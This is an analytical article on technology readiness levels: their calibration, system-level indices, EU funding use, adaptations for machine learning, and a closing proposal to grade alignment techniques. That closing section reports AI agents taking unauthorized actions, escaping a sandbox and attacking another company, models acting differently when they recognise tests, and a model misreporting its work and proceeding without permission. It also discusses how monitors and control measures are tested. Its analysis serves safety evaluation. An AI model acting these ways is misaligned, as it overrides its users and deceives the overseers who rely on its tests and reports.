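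Fahimian and Behdinan object that it wasn't clear what the experts meant by "more mature" or how their opinions were turned into ratios. Conrow also assumed that one set of coefficients would suit every technology. That is hard to believe given the two NASA projects, in which the last step to TRL 6 took more than half of the fiber seal's time and about a tenth of the thermal barrier's.

Fahimian and Behdinan used time instead of the experts' opinions. They calculated separate coefficients for seven NASA technologies, up to TRL 6, from the years each one took to reach each level. Time is measurable, but it is an odd measure of maturity, because a project that loses its funding for two years takes longer to reach the next level without its team learning anything more.

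Their test of the method is also weak. They checked that the ratios were consistent with each other. That check is useful for experts' judgments, because an expert may say that A is twice B, B is twice C, and A is three times C rather than four times. But ratios calculated from a single list of times are always consistent, apart from rounding, so passing the test is not evidence that the method works.

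The coefficients are also easy to misread. Fahimian and Behdinan concluded from them that the thermal barrier took twice as long to go from TRL 5 to TRL 6 as from TRL 1 to TRL 2, but in their own data the later step took 0.2 years and the earlier one 0.4. They had mistaken total times for the times of single steps.

The larger difficulty is that a program would need to know the spacing between its own technology's levels in advance. The times for a finished project come too late to help that project, and they vary too much among these seven to give much reason for applying them to another. An estimate of the months and money needed to reach the next level would be more useful to a manager than a better-spaced scale.

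### Mature parts in an immature system

The problem users ranked highest is that a system can fail even though every part works. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two technologies, which engineers had evaluated separately, used different units. The Marines' amphibious vehicle and the JASSM missile began with mature technologies but did badly in tests of the complete weapon.

Researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology developed a scale of nine integration readiness levels so that engineers could grade the connections between technologies as well as the technologies themselves. At level 1, engineers have only identified the interface between two technologies. At level 3, the two can exchange data that both can interpret, and at level 4, engineers can check that the data received match the data sent. Level 6 requires the technologies to specify what data they exchange, including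 the units. At level 9, the connection has worked in real missions.

The researchers applied the scale to past failures, including the Mars orbiter, and found that it would have identified the weak connections. This test is easy to pass because they already knew the causes. For example, a definition that mentions units of measurement will catch a mistake over units.

Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, combined the two scales into a system readiness level. They first divide every technology and integration level by 9, so that each runs from 0 to 1. Each technology then gets a score:

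score of technology i = (I₁ × T₁ + I₂ × T₂ + … + Iₙ × Tₙ) ÷ m

T₁ to Tₙ are the readiness values of all the technologies in the system, and I₁ to Iₙ measure how well each of them is integrated with technology i. I is 0 for two technologies with no connection and 1 for a technology's connection to itself. The variable m is the number of connections technology i has, including the one to itself. The system readiness level is the average of all the technologies' scores.

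Sauser and colleagues matched each system's score to a phase of a defense program. A system between 0.60 and 0.79 belongs in full development, one between 0.80 and 0.89 in production, and one at 0.90 or above in service. In an example that used invented grades and was based on a Navy system of 20 technologies, the system scored 0.76. One technology at TRL 9 scored only 0.58 because both its connections to other technologies were at level 5, a weakness that its TRL alone would not have shown.

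Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, objected at a defense industry conference that the formula multiplies and averages ordinal numbers (*The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, 2010). In his example with three technologies, the connection between technologies 1 and 2 is at integration level 1 and the connection between 2 and 3 is at level 7. He calculated the scores with no connection between technologies 1 and 3, then with a perfect one.

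| Technology | TRL | Score with 1 and 3 unconnected | Score with 1 and 3 perfectly connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Whole system | | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Technology 3 now scores 0.73, although its own readiness is only 6 divided by 9, or 0.67, because it is connected to a more mature technology. The whole system's score has also risen, even though the connection between 1 and 2 is as bad as before. Under this formula, a designer could raise a system's score by adding a connection the system doesn't need.

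The average can also make a broken system look finished. For example, ten technologies, all at TRL 9, could be connected in a row by interfaces that are perfect except for the middle one, which is at level 1, so the two halves can't exchange anything. The two technologies on either side of the gap score 0.70 and the other eight score 1, so the system gets 0.94, which is in the range for a system in service.

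Sauser emailed Kujawski that his group could present counterarguments and that the method was working well for its customers, and he offered to put Kujawski in touch with them. In its paper, the group also warns against judging a system by the combined number alone and recommends looking at each technology's score. Anyone who did that for the ten technologies would notice the two scores of 0.70. But the combined number is of little use if officials follow this advice, and those in a hurry will read only that number.

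The formula's conventions are also somewhat arbitrary. The group originally gave any two unconnected technologies an integration level of 9, but later changed it to 0 because the 9s pushed the scores too high.

Kujawski suggested reporting the lowest readiness level and the lowest integration level, which would be 6 and 1 for his first example. For the ten technologies, they would be 9 and 1, which shows the problem immediately. The lowest grade is valid to report on an ordinal scale, but it can cause unnecessary alarm. At BP, a blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency, dropped to TRL 3 because nobody had tested its new valves undersea. An engineering manager said that testing the valves in a pressure chamber could have raised them to TRL 5 very quickly. Kujawski's other suggestion, a table of all the grades, would have shown that only the valves were behind.

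Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, reported that several major defense programs had started using the system readiness level formula without adequate scrutiny. McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, worked out four properties that such a formula should have. John Deere's engineers explored using the formula on one project but gave up because, they said, the math didn't work. A NASA technologist said that everybody wanted a system readiness level but nobody had come up with a useful one. Olechowski and colleagues doubt that any single number can describe a complex system, and Kujawski's examples support that doubt.

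### The scale in European research funding

The European Union adopted the scale for much more than spacecraft and weapons. In 2011 a group of industry experts advising the European Commission recommended using it across the EU's research funding. From 2014 many calls for proposals in Horizon 2020, the EU's main research program, specified the levels at which a project should start and finish. Under the nanotechnology calls, for example, projects were expected to start at TRL 4 or 5 and aim for TRL 6.

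Héder (2017) argues in *From NASA to EU* that the scale lost much of its detail between NASA and the EU. NASA researchers set out seven levels in a 1989 paper and required different levels for different equipment. They would accept electronics for a mission after ground tests at level 5, but wanted propulsion systems to reach at least level 6 and preferably level 7. NASA also let its early research and its more focused projects overlap by two levels, so that a technology didn't have to change hands at a fixed point. The European Commission defined each level in about a line and, outside a few fields such as space, gave applicants no guidelines for assessing themselves.

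The scale suits some fields poorly. Space is much the same as it was in 1995, so a part that worked there then should still work, but software runs in an environment that other people keep changing. SHA-1, a method for verifying that nobody has altered a file, was safe when it came out in 1995. By 2015, faster computers had cut the cost of forging a match to about $100,000. SHA-1 had become obsolete without anyone changing it, and the scale has no level for a proven technology that becomes obsolete. Héder concludes that a grade for information technology needs a date and a stated environment.

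He also thinks the EU underestimated the cost and risk of the upper levels. One program offered grants of up to €3 million to take a technology from TRL 6 to TRL 9, although he expected this work to cost at least ten times as much as earlier development. At Boeing, most projects had reached TRL 6 before the company committed 10 percent of the total funds. The expert group also treated research's failure to reach the market as a defect to fix, but even if only one technology in ten dropped out at each step, 43 percent of those at TRL 1 would reach TRL 9. If one in five dropped out, only 17 percent would.

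Tying funding to a rating also changes how people rate. A weapon program has a reason to overrate its technology, but a company whose product is already at TRL 6 could qualify for a funding call that starts at TRL 4 by underrating it. Héder predicted confusion and abuse, but had no data on outcomes because hardly any of the projects had finished when he wrote. The claim that the scale has done more harm than good in Europe would need such data, though his criticism of the lack of guidelines doesn't.

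### Readiness levels as a starting point for discussion

Defenders of the scale can accept much of this criticism because they don't claim that a level is a precise measurement. iNEMI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a guide for the electronics industry, describes the levels as shorthand labels that express a "subjective, but expert, view" of a technology's maturity. Tomaschek and colleagues suggest that some of the difficulties arose because organizations used the levels for more than their original purpose. NASA wanted researchers and mission planners to mean the same thing when they called something ready, and the steps between levels don't have to be equal for that.

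On this view, the scale was working properly when reviewers at Bombardier argued over whether a simulation was enough. They discovered that they disagreed about the evidence before the company relied on it. If they had only asked the developer whether the part was ready, they might never have discussed the test.

This defense depends on people having the discussion. Another Bombardier engineer admitted that the company's staff "generate lists" of levels and then "pretty much use them listlessly". The discussion also helps the engineers who take part more than it helps an official at a milestone review, who may see a 6 in a summary without learning that two reviewers wanted to give a 5. GAO's procedure at least records the objections of a program's managers, who attach a written response to the assessment report. An official who wants to know how firm a rating is could also ask where the assessors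 disagreed.

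## Readiness scales rewritten for machine learning

Engineers build a machine learning system by training a program, called a model, on a large set of examples instead of writing out the rules it follows. The training procedure adjusts the model until it does well on the examples. The original readiness scale works poorly for software in general, and machine learning adds further problems.

Suppose the seeker on the imaginary Army missile uses a model trained on desert pictures to tell tanks from trucks. A prototype could find its targets on a desert range, earn TRL 7, and then miss them in a jungle even though no part was broken. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, whereas a model's failures depend on context. An official therefore learns less from one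 successful field demonstration of a model than from one of a gearbox.

A model can also get worse after release even if nobody changes it, because its inputs stop resembling its training examples. A supplier might change the format of its data, or an enemy might repaint its vehicles. Users can cause this too, for instance by giving a medical model only the slides they find hard to read. The model may then be overconfident, which makes the problem harder to notice.

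The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer examples, but a retrained model is partly a new system. Retraining can change a model's answers to questions it used to get right, whereas replacing a valve leaves the rest of an engine unchanged. An upgrade doesn't inherit TRL 9, so a seeker that the Army retrained every month would rarely be at that level.

### Ten levels, starting from zero

In June 2020, Lavin and Renard proposed a readiness scale for machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*. They admired the discipline of spacecraft engineering but thought NASA's full process was excessive for most software. A longer preprint, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, followed in 2021, and a 15-author journal version (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2022) appeared under the same title.

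| Level | Stage | What the team must do | What the review covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Turn an idea into sound mathematics | The research leader alone checks the reasoning |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers check the rigor |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Test in simulations close to real conditions; write formal requirements | Whether the results support the claims and others can reproduce them |
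| 3 | System development | Rewrite rough research code as a sound prototype | Engineers join, and check software and data practices |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Demonstrate a possible use on real data | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5 | Capability | Hand over from researchers to a mixed product team | Whether all the research requirements are met and the product's are agreed |
| 6 | Application development | Write code fit for users | Code quality and legal compliance |
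| 7 | Integration | Connect the model to existing systems | Data pipelines and tests of critical scenarios |
| 8 | Mission-ready | Show the final form working in expected conditions | Every requirement, with everyone who has a stake |
| 9 | Deployment | Monitor the system and plan the next version | Repeated at regular intervals for as long as the system runs |

The middle levels resemble those used for weapons, but their requirements concern data more than hardware. A team can start with synthetic data but must show real data from the intended use at level 4. At level 8, the team might run the model in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but nobody acts on its outputs.

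Level 9 differs most from the original, because Lavin and colleagues treat it as ongoing work, with automatic checks for shifts in the incoming data or the model's performance.

"Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems" recommends making the level 5 review hard to pass, because passing commits the organization to paying for a product. According to the paper, companies commonly avoid the review by adjusting someone else's trained model on their own data and releasing it, which skips levels 5 to 7.

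A system with several components gets the grade of its lowest-graded component, which avoids the averaging that spoiled some attempts to grade whole weapon systems.

### Reviews, cards and steps backward

At each gate, the reviewers either pass the technology or give the team a list of specific tasks. They also go through an ethics checklist every time, because the panel changes as the project moves from researchers to engineers to managers. Each requirement has a risk score, which is its probability of failure multiplied by its value on a scale of 1 to 10. A requirement with a 10 percent chance of failure and a value of 8 scores 0.8, the same as one with a 40 percent chance and a value of 2. The score helps rank risks but, like an average of readiness levels, it is calculated from rough ratings.

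Each technology has a record called a TRL card, which grows at each level. The card lists the owners and reviewers, and the versions of the code, model and data. It also includes things that researchers know but seldom write down, such as biases in the data and cases where the model fails.

Lavin and Renard published part of a card for software that decides how to tilt solar panels through the day. At level 7, it records that the team used a pilot dataset from the client and simulated data derived from it, and that the software was stable in 98.8 percent of simulated scenarios. It also records an assumption that the panels move almost exactly as instructed. A client with old, sticking motors could see from the card that the 98.8 percent might not apply to them. (The card gives the product's owner and reviewer as S. Wozniak and S. Jobs, so not all of it is real.)

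Technologies are expected to move down the scale as well as up. Lavin and colleagues call a return to an earlier level a switchback, and a component that goes back has to meet the requirements and pass the reviews again. Some switchbacks happen when the team discovers a gap, for example that its vision software works only with a type of camera the factory doesn't have. Reviewers order others, often because money or priorities have changed. Two others are built into the process, one from level 4 to level 2 for more research and one from level 9 after release.

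The paper is inconsistent about how far back a released system must go when it is changed. Its description of level 9 sends the system back to level 7 or earlier after any change, but another passage sends it back to level 4. The difference decides whether the rule is workable for a model that needs frequent retraining, because returning to level 7 means repeating the integration tests, while returning to level 4 means repeating most of the product's development.

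Lavin and colleagues also advise against returning to a level that the team never went through. This is sensible, since a product team may have nobody who can do basic research, but it means that a company that starts at level 3 or 4 with another firm's model can't go back to level 2 when the fault lies in the model itself.

Researchers who adapted the scale for machine learning criticize the traditional version for assuming steady progress upward. The criticism fits milestone reviews, where a falling grade counts against a program, but it fits the scale itself less well, because NASA's rules already lower the grade of proven equipment when its design or operating environment changes.

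### A meteor detector from level 1 to level 9

One example in the 2022 paper is a NASA project that has used hundreds of ordinary security cameras to watch the night sky for meteors since 2010. Scientists used to collect hard disks of video, calculate the path of each streak of light, and decide by eye whether it was a meteor, a plane, a bird or a cloud. In 2017 the Frontier Development Lab, an AI research program for NASA and the European Space Agency, set out to automate the work.

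At level 1 the team studied what else shows up in the pictures, including satellites, plane tail lights and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3 it built a crude version of the whole system, from video to answer, before improving any single part. Astronomers, product managers and machine learning researchers took part in the level 4 review. They pressed the team to compare its model with existing methods and helped it deal with unbalanced data, where some kinds of object are much more common than others.

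For level 5, the team built a website where users could see the previous night's meteors and check the model's decisions. Users gave feedback almost daily, which led to a better training method at level 6. Level 7 was awkward because the model had to fit into a camera system that other organizations had begun building years earlier.

At level 8 the team tried to use a decade of unlabeled video. The technique raised the scores slightly, but the team sent it back to level 7 for the next version to avoid delaying the rest. Since release, the team has had to watch for smoke, unusual weather and, in Australia and New Zealand, fireflies that the model mistakes for meteors.

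The camera network has since grown sixfold, and the project has discovered ten new meteor showers. Lavin and colleagues say this and their other cases demonstrate the "efficacy" of their scale, but they compared none of them with a similar project that didn't use it. Most of the gain here probably came from replacing hand sorting with software, which any competent team might have done. The lab also started three years before the first version of the scale appeared, so the account of the early levels may have been partly reconstructed afterward.

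The claims about what the scale prevented are guesses by people close to the work. For example, the paper states that the team would likely have missed its methods for unbalanced data without the mixed panel at level 4. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to invite astronomers to the review, but a team could invite them without using any levels. The paper compares the scale to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot.

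### Five criteria for military AI

Browne and Bailey keep staged readiness but add five criteria that a military AI system must meet as it moves through the stages. They limit the proposal to systems with specific tasks, such as recognizing targets or planning routes. Browne is an Air Force test pilot and program manager, and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University.

| Criterion | Question for the assessors | Possible evidence |
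|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement? | Testers try to provoke a forbidden action |
| Justified confidence | Do the test results justify relying on it, including under stress? | Error rates across many scenarios |
| Governance | Who watches it after release, and can they stop it? | Audits, monitoring, a kill switch, the right to inspect the model |
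| Data readiness | Do the data cover the conditions it will meet? | Statistics on the training data, tests from realistic missions |
| Human readiness | Do operators know when to trust it and when not to? | Training records and field exercises |

Under these criteria, an assessor of the desert-trained seeker's data would notice the missing jungle pictures, and an assessor of confidence would see the seeker fail in jungle tests. Both would recommend collecting the pictures and retraining.

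Browne and Bailey call alignment "arguably the foremost criterion", because a system that pursues the wrong aim does active harm. Their example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area looking for something to attack. It must respect no-strike zones and cease-fires, and must not hunt for targets beyond its orders. The criterion grades one system in one role, not the maturity of the methods used to align it.

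They admit that nobody can be completely sure of a system's alignment and that people have to decide how much certainty is enough. Under one threshold they suggest, a system passes if extensive testing reveals no violation of certain constraints. The assurance this gives depends on the number of tests. A munition that would break a rule in 3 of every 1,000 situations still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without a violation. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble combat, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

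A low score on one criterion, such as alignment or confidence, should in some cases be "a show-stopper until corrected". In others, an urgent need could justify fielding a system that only partly meets a criterion, as long as commanders know about the shortfall and take precautions. Browne and Bailey don't give a rule for telling these cases apart, so whoever makes the decision chooses whether one bad score blocks deployment. The old Milestone B law also allowed waivers, but the official had to justify them to Congress in writing.

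They recommend that an independent team do the assessment, to counter developers' optimism. They don't report having tried the criteria on a real system. An earlier version, Browne, Pike and Bailey's *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (2024), included case studies in which systems with high TRLs fell short on the AI-specific criteria. But the systems were hypothetical, so the cases illustrate how the grading works without testing it.

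### Grading from a written description

Readiness panels take time and skilled people. In *RAIL* (August 2026), Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez tried to replace the panel with a program that reads a description of an AI project and assigns it a level.

They first merged three earlier frameworks into one scale of nine levels: the scale by Lavin and colleagues, a 2019 model that grades an innovation by its weakest dimension, and a European Commission study, whose second edition is Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*. The Commission study's researchers plotted readiness against generality, because a technology can be ready for one narrow task long before it is ready for a wide range of them. They judged general AI to be far from high readiness, though that judgment is now four years old. The distinction still matters on the merged scale, where a project that claims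 to recognize any vehicle but has evidence only for tanks gets the lower grade that its evidence supports for the broad claim.

The level depends mainly on where the evidence came from, such as a benchmark, real data or a live trial. A project whose description reveals a serious gap can't rise above a cap:

final level = min(evidence level, six caps, certification limit)

The caps cover the project's specification, access to data, data quality, legality, expert knowledge and algorithm. Each cap is 9 if there is no known gap, and 6 or 4 if there is one. The certification limit is 7 for a regulated field such as medicine if the description doesn't mention official approval, and 9 otherwise. If the seeker had passed a live trial (level 7) but, according to its description, the Army might not have the legal right to use its training pictures, it would get min(7, 4, 9) = 4.

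A separate copy of a language model sets each cap, another judges the evidence, and ordinary code takes the minimum. A final copy, the "chief expert", reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

The caps apply only to gaps that the description mentions. In the test, a thesis on tomato detection dropped from level 5 to level 4 because its author acknowledged that the validation images were unbalanced. If the author hadn't mentioned the problem, the thesis would have stayed at level 5. This may do little harm with old theses, but a company applying for money would soon learn to leave such problems out of its description.

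The test used ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution in Mexico. The researchers ran the same model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, in four ways.

| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original NASA scale, single prompt | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| European AI version, single prompt | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Merged scale, single prompt | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Merged scale, full panel | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

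The European version rated six of the ten theses at level 7, a prototype in real use, which is hard to believe of student projects. One of the six had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. Vasquez and colleagues conclude that a single prompt lets an impressive result outweigh a stated limitation. They could not measure accuracy because no expert had graded the theses and they knew of no public dataset of graded AI projects.

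Without expert grades, the only evidence for the panel is that its grades look reasonable, and low grades will look reasonable for almost any set of theses. Always answering 5 would have matched the panel on six of the ten theses. The panel agreed with the single prompt on eight and took six times as long. It gained nothing from its chief expert, who never lowered a grade in the records the researchers checked. They ran each method with one fixed random seed, so they also don't know whether the program would give a thesis the same grade twice.

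In an earlier study, Betancourt and others reportedly adapted two language models to estimate readiness levels on the original scale through conversation, then compared the estimates with those of human experts on eight prototypes. The estimates matched the experts' on four prototypes, were within one level on three, and were off by more than one level on the last. Eight prototypes are too few to establish how reliable the method is.

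### Grades without outcomes

Medical researchers have started using adapted scales to sort published studies. For *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review of AI used with electrical brain implants, two reviewers rated each study independently and chose the lower level when the evidence was unclear. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* combines the levels with six other ratings, such as whether anyone had validated a model on outside data. These grades help show how far a field is from clinical use, but they don't track the systems over time.

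None of this work links a machine learning system's grade to its later failures or costs, and the literature review by Vasquez and colleagues doesn't mention any study that does. The evidence consists of proposals, worked examples and small tests of how a program assigns grades. GAO's audits of weapons programs at least compared grades with overruns, whatever the faults of the comparison.

A company that used the scale by Lavin and colleagues could start to fill this gap with its own records, since each card has a level, a version history and a list of known weaknesses. It could check whether systems that skipped a level, or returned to level 7 instead of level 4 after retraining, had more failures in the following year. It would have to account for project difficulty, because teams may skip levels mostly on easy projects.

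It would also need honest grades, but Lavin and colleagues suggest that companies set teams target dates for reaching particular levels, which would give every team a reason to grade its own work generously.

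## Proposals to grade alignment techniques by readiness

The readiness scales for machine learning grade a whole system, such as a meteor detector or a loitering munition. An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, or for checking that it does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward answers that people rate highly. Another example is a monitor, a separate program that checks a model's actions and raises an alarm when one looks wrong.

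A company that relies on an alignment technique to control a powerful model needs to know how well proven it is. Technology readiness levels grade that kind of evidence for engines and sensors, and in principle they could do so for alignment techniques. Hardly anyone has developed the idea beyond a one-sentence suggestion.

### What exists so far

*AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, applies NASA's scale to alignment by name. It says a solution must keep working as AI becomes more capable, hold up in new situations and under attack, cost little enough that developers will use it, and be feasible with foreseeable technology. On feasibility, it states that most of the solutions it discusses have "very low Technology Readiness Levels". It doesn't assign a level to any technique or set out what evidence each level would require.

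Nobody seems to have published a full readiness scale for alignment techniques, with a definition and required evidence at each level. Four web searches and two preprint searches found none, so no such scale is well known, though one could exist. Vasquez and colleagues reviewed AI readiness scales in August 2026 and described versions for armies, clinics, public agencies and businesses, all of which grade an application or an organization.

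The textbook's remark is also hard to assess, because a readiness level applies to a design for a particular use. Companies have used RLHF in public chatbots for years, so it is at TRL 9 for making a chatbot helpful and polite. Nobody has tried it on a system that knows far more than the people rating its answers.

Informed people disagree about how well RLHF would work beyond chatbots. In a 2025 blog post, Anthropic judged that RLHF and its relative Constitutional AI, in which a model rates answers against written principles, could adequately align early artificial general intelligence, at least under ideal circumstances. The textbook calls the same methods fragile and insufficient on their own. Both sides could accept a 9 for chatbots, so a grade would not resolve their disagreement unless it specified the use.

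### Scales that grade something else

Several AI safety scales are easy to confuse with readiness levels. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023), for example, ranks possible worlds by how hard alignment turns out to be. In the easiest worlds, prompting, RLHF or Constitutional AI is enough. Level 4 also requires better ways of overseeing a model's work, level 6 requires tools for looking inside it, and at level 10 alignment is impossible in principle. RLHF could therefore be at TRL 9 in chatbots and still be insufficient in a level 6 world.

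Commenters on the post disagreed even about the easy levels. John Wentworth argued that RLHF rewards a model for fooling its raters, so plain prompting would still work in some worlds too hard for RLHF. Martin replied that in easy worlds careful feedback makes models more reliable than prompting alone. Joseph Bloom found the scale useful for explaining the field, and possibly for funding decisions, but thought it rested on conjecture about systems nobody had observed. Martin largely accepted this and said he had written for people in governance and strategy.

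A readiness scale would have stronger evidence behind it, since it would grade techniques only on tests that someone has run. But it couldn't predict how a technique would do on a system that doesn't exist yet, which is what Martin was trying to think about.

Evan Hubinger's "tech tree" for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, puts research goals in order. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" include levels that rank how strong an assurance developers can give about a system. Company safety frameworks mostly grade what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading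 the frameworks themselves.

| Scale | What it ranks | What a high level means |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's ten levels | How hard alignment is | Known techniques would fail |
| Hubinger's tech tree | Research goals | A later goal in the order |
| Guaranteed safe AI levels | Strength of assurance | A stronger assurance of safety |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | What a model can do | A more dangerous model |
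| Readiness of a technique | Evidence from tests and use | A record in real conditions |

A readiness scale would complement the Preparedness Framework, which measures how dangerous the model is, by measuring how well proven the safeguard is.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) contains a template for research papers that is the closest thing to a readiness grade. Researchers must say whether they claim alignment for a trained model, its individual responses, its interactions with users, or a deployment. They then list their evidence, and may enter "not measured". A benchmark score, for example, is good evidence about a model's responses to fixed inputs but no evidence about whether the model asks a user to clarify a vague request.

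The template's four kinds of claim progress from the laboratory toward real use, roughly as the readiness scale does, but the template doesn't rank how thorough the evidence is at each step. A company could write "deployment" after one week with ten users or after a year with ten million.

### What grades would be good for

When a paper reports that a method halved some unwanted behavior in a test, readers can easily assume that the method is already in the models they use, or would work there. A readiness grade of 4 beside the headline would correct that impression.

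Grades would also make disagreements about alignment more specific. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post from a technical alignment researcher, rejects the argument that current alignment is "good enough" for AI systems to take over alignment research. It calls for progress on honesty, intent-following, monitoring, and multi-agent systems. People who disagree about whether alignment is "good enough" may have different methods or jobs in mind. If they had to name the method, the job, and the readiness level, some of the disagreement would probably disappear, and the rest would be about test results.

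Funders could use grades to decide which projects to stop funding. A foundation might pay for a new oversight method on the condition that it moves from TRL 3 to TRL 5 in two years. If the method is still at TRL 3 after four years, the foundation can justify spending its money elsewhere without relying on who argues best. It would also need to ask why the method stalled. The middle levels require access to the most capable models, which companies control, so a university group with a good idea may be stuck at TRL 4. Pentagon laboratories had a similar problem when their funding stopped at TRL 5.

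*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* gives reasons for grading that apply almost unchanged to grading alignment techniques. Grades can expose shortcomings, and public grades can push companies to improve if people see the grades as legitimate. Grading would also give some practice to regulators who may one day have to judge safeguards.

### A worked example: monitoring an agent that works alone

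The standard definitions adapt fairly easily to alignment techniques. The illustrative levels below replace hardware with models and keep the order of the test settings.

| TRL | What developers would have to show for an alignment technique |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | An argument or observation that it might work, then a specific method |
| 3 | An effect on a small model or an artificial task |
| 4 | All the parts working together on a research model |
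| 5 | An effect on a current leading model in simulated tasks |
| 6 | The same in tests that reproduce the important stresses of real use |
| 7 | A trial in real work, with limited access and close supervision |
| 8 | The final version, in the model as released, passing every test |
| 9 | A record of success in general use, with failures counted |

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its tests before deployment had missed some failures of a model that could work on its own for long stretches. During internal use, the model took actions its users hadn't authorized, and OpenAI paused access.

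OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on the real incidents. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so it trained the model on that skill. OpenAI said it also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions rather than each one alone. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

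OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

| Evidence | Level it would support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original tests before deployment | 5 | They left out the stress that mattered |
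| Training on remembering instructions, which kept the model aligned through longer sessions | 5 | A current model, outside real work |
| The monitor on replayed sessions | 6 | Conditions taken from real use, but few of them |
| The restored access with the monitor running | 7, if it goes well | Real work under supervision |

An optimistic grader could have given the original alignment work a 6 before the incidents. That grade would have been wrong because the tests covered too little of what happens over a long session. The problem showed up in the internal trial, much as a radio's problems show up in a flight trial.

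The replay is a good relevant environment because the situations came from real work and OpenAI knew they were hard. But OpenAI had already seen these failures, and if the engineers consulted them when designing the monitor, catching them again is weak evidence that it would catch new kinds of mistakes. A grader would also want to know how many sessions OpenAI replayed and whether anyone outside the team judged the missed actions.

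The strongest evidence is OpenAI's finding that models that improved on the new evaluations also behaved more safely in production. The literature on machine learning readiness has little other evidence linking test results to outcomes in real use.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A solar cell in a vacuum chamber performs the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. If a model oversteps its instructions in 2 percent of real sessions, but recognizes four out of five tests and never oversteps in those, the measured rate will be 0.4 percent. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

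The French textbook argues that, with current techniques, nobody can tell whether a highly capable model is aligned or is only behaving well until it has a better chance to misbehave. If so, a test could reproduce every physical detail of real use and still not qualify a technique for TRL 6, because the model might behave differently when it is being tested.

One response is to measure evaluation awareness and not count results when it is high. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines would have developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further progress. A readiness scale could apply the same rule by capping a technique at TRL 5 until the model under test can seldom tell tests from real use. Any measure of recognition may miss some of it, though, so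 a low figure deserves less trust than a high one.

A second reply is to start with safeguards that developers can test without trusting the model. The textbook separates alignment, which tries to give a model the goal of staying within its limits, from control, which tries to keep it there whatever its goals are. Developers can test a control measure by training a model to defeat it and checking whether the model succeeds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a test, in which teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to reach the internet from an isolated training environment.

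Control measures could therefore be graded accurately sooner than alignment training, though they can also fail unexpectedly in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and it now trains its leading models with no live internet access. That is sensible, but it makes training less like the conditions in which people will use the models, so the relevant environment becomes harder to build for everything else.

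Martin gave a third reply when Wentworth remarked that nobody would need the more elaborate oversight methods if sandbox tests really worked. He had meant that researchers should study models that misbehave, find out why, and derive rules that would still hold for more powerful systems, not that developers should release a model because it showed no misbehavior in tests. This research would be valuable, but on the illustrative scale it is work at TRL 1 to 3, which is far too early to justify a release.

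### When the next model arrives

A grade that a technique earns on one model may not carry over to the next. A recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

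The two models came from the same company less than a month apart, so their methods were presumably similar. Any grade those methods had earned on GPT-6 Astra would have been misleading for GPT-6.1. OpenAI hopes to build later models from the same base with more reinforcement learning, which may show how much of the loss it can recover.

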